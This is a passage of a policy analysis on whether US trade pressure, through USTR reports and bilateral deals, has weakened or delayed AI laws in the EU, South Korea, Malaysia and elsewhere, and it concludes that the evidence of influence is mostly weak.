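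USTR's 2026 edition lists AI laws among several kinds of digital barrier. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), an article by a campaigner at the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that USTR lists the EU AI Act, as it did the year before, and adds the AI policies of five other jurisdictions. Most of the additions concern support for local AI industries. Japan appears because it subsidises domestic AI infrastructure, and South Korea and Ecuador because of their public purchasing rules. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) reports that the new Korean entry cites limits the science ministry placed on bids for high-performance AI chips in May 2025. The EU entry therefore seems to be the only one mainly about a law regulating AI risks.

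Companies supply much of the material for USTR's National Trade Estimate report. CCIA (2026) sent USTR a list of 516 digital barriers, enacted or proposed, in 61 countries. Opinions about what belongs in the report also change with the administration. St. Louis writes that Biden officials accepted that a public-interest regulation is not necessarily a trade barrier, and that the Trump administration reversed this position. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* calls the report "a value judgment". That seems fair, so an entry is good evidence that Washington dislikes a law but poor evidence that the law is protectionist.

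### What the official texts promise

| Text or event | Does it name AI rules? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| US letter on the EU code of practice, April 2025 | Yes, the code for general-purpose models | No, it was a request |
| EU–US joint statement, August 2025 | No, only "unjustified digital trade barriers" | No |
| US–Malaysia agreement, October 2025 | Its known digital commitments concern taxes, social media, cloud services and internet traffic | It has the form of a treaty, but a Malaysian minister calls it non-binding |
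| US–South Korea terms, November 2025 | No, only digital services in general | A political commitment, which the two governments planned to record under their trade agreement |
| US trade barriers report, March 2026 | Yes, the EU AI Act and five other AI policies | No |
| USMCA review, 2026 | No known text from the review does | The agreement binds, but the review does not by itself change it |

The most direct American objection to an AI safety rule came in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission published the code on 10 July, about ten weeks after its 2 May target. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners had also commented on the drafts, so the letter alone cannot account for the delay. The final code still called for external evaluators, with exceptions. OpenAI,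 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused.

The EU–US statement is more revealing because its negotiators named the European laws they wanted to discuss. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU promises to ease the effects of its deforestation law and its carbon charge on imports, and to propose changes to its rules on companies' responsibility for their suppliers. It makes no similar promise on the AI Act. The statement mentions AI only in a plan to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The two sides also commit to address unjustified digital barriers, and the EU confirms that it will not charge online companies for using telecoms networks. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the framework as non-binding.

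Governments can still invoke a general promise long after it is made. In May 2026, when EU legislators provisionally agreed to remove import duties on American goods, USTR replied that Brussels also had to address the regulatory matters in the 2025 deal, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). Because the 2025 statement does not define "unjustified", the United States can argue that the word covers almost any digital rule.

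South Korea's promise is somewhat firmer. According to USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*, both countries commit to ensure that American companies do not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, such as network fees and platform regulation. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) has the same wording. A chatbot is a digital service in the ordinary sense, so the United States could use the clause against South Korea's AI law. In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was still hoping for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026).

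The deals with other Asian countries are the most formal. By March 2026 the United States had signed reciprocal trade agreements with Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). It had only announced frameworks with India, Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) suggests that the digital clauses could become a template for future American agreements.

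Digital Policy Alert reports that Malaysia agreed to drop a contribution requirement for American social media and cloud providers, to apply its laws to them without discrimination, and to repeal or suspend a directive on routing internet traffic. Whether these commitments bind Malaysia is disputed. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) reproduces a text written like a treaty between "Parties". But Malaysia's digital minister told parliament that it was non-binding, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025). In Malay Mail's *‘Not mandatory, just consultation’* (2025), the trade minister says that Article 3.3, which concerns digital agreements with other countries, requires Malaysia to consult the United States first but not to get its approval.

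For an AI law, the missing exceptions could matter more than the promises. The American Prospect reports that the digital chapters with Malaysia and Cambodia lack broad exemptions for future regulation of the technology industry. If Malaysia adopted the invented law, it would have to argue that the law did not discriminate, because it would have no express exception for safe AI like the one in the source code clause between the EU and Singapore.

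The USMCA already binds its members, who can decide at the 2026 review whether to extend it. Asia Business Daily reports that USTR's *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the review among the agency's main tasks. The possible side letter on model weights would be the first change to the agreement to deal directly with AI safety, but no government is known to have published one.

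### Did the pressure delay the AI Act?

Digital taxes show what convincing evidence of influence looks like, because the United States asked for one thing, threatened a penalty and got what it had asked for. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Two days later Canada announced it would drop the tax and linked the decision to the talks. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, counts seven American deals in which the other government promises, in very similar words, not to impose such a tax.

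The case that trade pressure influenced the AI Act rests on timing and one remark. The EU and the United States issued their joint statement in August 2025. On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the EU adopted the delay in July 2026. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times quoted an unnamed senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. The remark is evidence that the two sides discussed changing the Act, but it does not show that the Commission would otherwise have kept the original dates.

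Europe had its own reasons to delay. Mario Draghi's report, which criticised overlapping technology laws, came out in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then changed its mind, officially because the technical standards were late. This is a serious reason, since companies would have had to prove compliance without agreed tests. American pressure, European lobbying and the missing standards were all reasons to delay, so the delay alone is not evidence of which mattered most.

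The EU's choice of which duties to delay is more informative. The American letter of April 2025 was about general-purpose models, and American companies make most of the leading ones. But the EU kept its timetable for the rules on those models, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The postponed duties cover uses such as recruitment software, where European companies have at least as much to gain from a delay as American ones. If Washington had steered the amendments, the EU would more likely have delayed the rules for general-purpose models instead. However, the Commission can use its powers gently without saying so, and such restraint would be very hard to trace to Washington.

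Critics of the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital laws tend to claim less than their language suggests. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, and other US organisations warned in an April letter that established laws were not safe from "diplomatic bullying", but they based their objection on the effects of the changes "regardless of intent". Ifri (2026), a French think tank, describes a systematic American campaign against technology rules in both the United States and Europe. Although that campaign is well documented, its effect on the AI Act's dates is not well documented.

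European politicians have also become more willing to defend the Act in public. On 20 May 2026 the European Parliament voted 527 to 62, with 59 abstentions, for a resolution on AI and trade that treats the Act as an international benchmark. Negotiators had agreed two weeks earlier to postpone part of the Act, so many members evidently saw no contradiction between the delay and resisting foreign pressure on the law.

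### South Korea's year without fines

The sequence of events in South Korea looks just as suggestive of trade pressure affecting AI rules. In 2025 the trade group CCIA objected to the computing threshold in the draft decree. In November the government promised not to put up unnecessary barriers to American digital companies, and in January 2026 the AI law took effect with a grace period of at least a year before fines.

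The ministry's own timetable is a simpler explanation for the grace period. The ministry had planned to publish the draft decree by the end of June 2025 but did not publish it until 8 September, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Companies therefore had about four and a half months between seeing the first detailed rules and having to follow them, which gave the ministry an obvious reason not to punish mistakes at once. The government also wants to build a domestic AI industry, and the grace period helps Korean start-ups as much as American companies.

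The details of the law support the same conclusion. The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" but will still investigate in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life. The final decree kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, alongside further criteria.

The duty on some foreign companies to appoint a local representative also survived. Besides the threshold of a million daily users, it has thresholds for the previous year's revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total or 10 billion won from AI services. If American pressure had shaped the decree, this duty would have been a natural one to remove.

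The November 2025 promise may have made officials more comfortable with lenient enforcement, but the evidence shows only the order of events. The case that trade pressure influenced South Korea will be much stronger if, when the grace period ends, the country either fines Korean companies but extends the grace period for American ones, or drops the threshold after a specific American demand.

Trade pressure could also discourage governments from proposing AI laws at all, which would leave few traces. The known cases do not suggest that this effect is overwhelming. South Korea's law took effect about ten weeks after the November terms, and Vietnam's took effect in March 2026, after the country had agreed a framework with the United States.

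### Do these rules single out American companies?

Trump has said that digital taxes and regulations are designed to harm American technology and "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". ITIF (2026), an American think tank, quotes him in calling for a broad Section 301 investigation. Its most detailed argument, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), is about the Digital Markets Act. Five of the first six companies that the EU placed under that law were American, which gives the complaint some force, although the sixth was the Chinese owner of TikTok.

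The complaint is weaker for the AI Act. ICLE, an American research centre, told USTR that the Act and several other EU laws each cost, or are likely to cost, major American technology companies more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. Even if the estimate is right, a high cost does not show discrimination. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to every provider that offers one in the EU, including Mistral and Chinese developers. American companies pay more in total mainly because they release more of the most powerful models.

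The EU usually replies that it has a sovereign right to regulate within its territory and that its rules apply to all companies, wherever they come from. A neutral rule can still be unfair if its threshold happens to exempt competitors, as CCIA argued South Korea's threshold did for DeepSeek. A government can avoid this by also testing smaller models that prove equally dangerous. A tender for AI chips that excluded foreign suppliers would be much harder to defend, but a complaint about such a tender is no reason to relax a safety rule.
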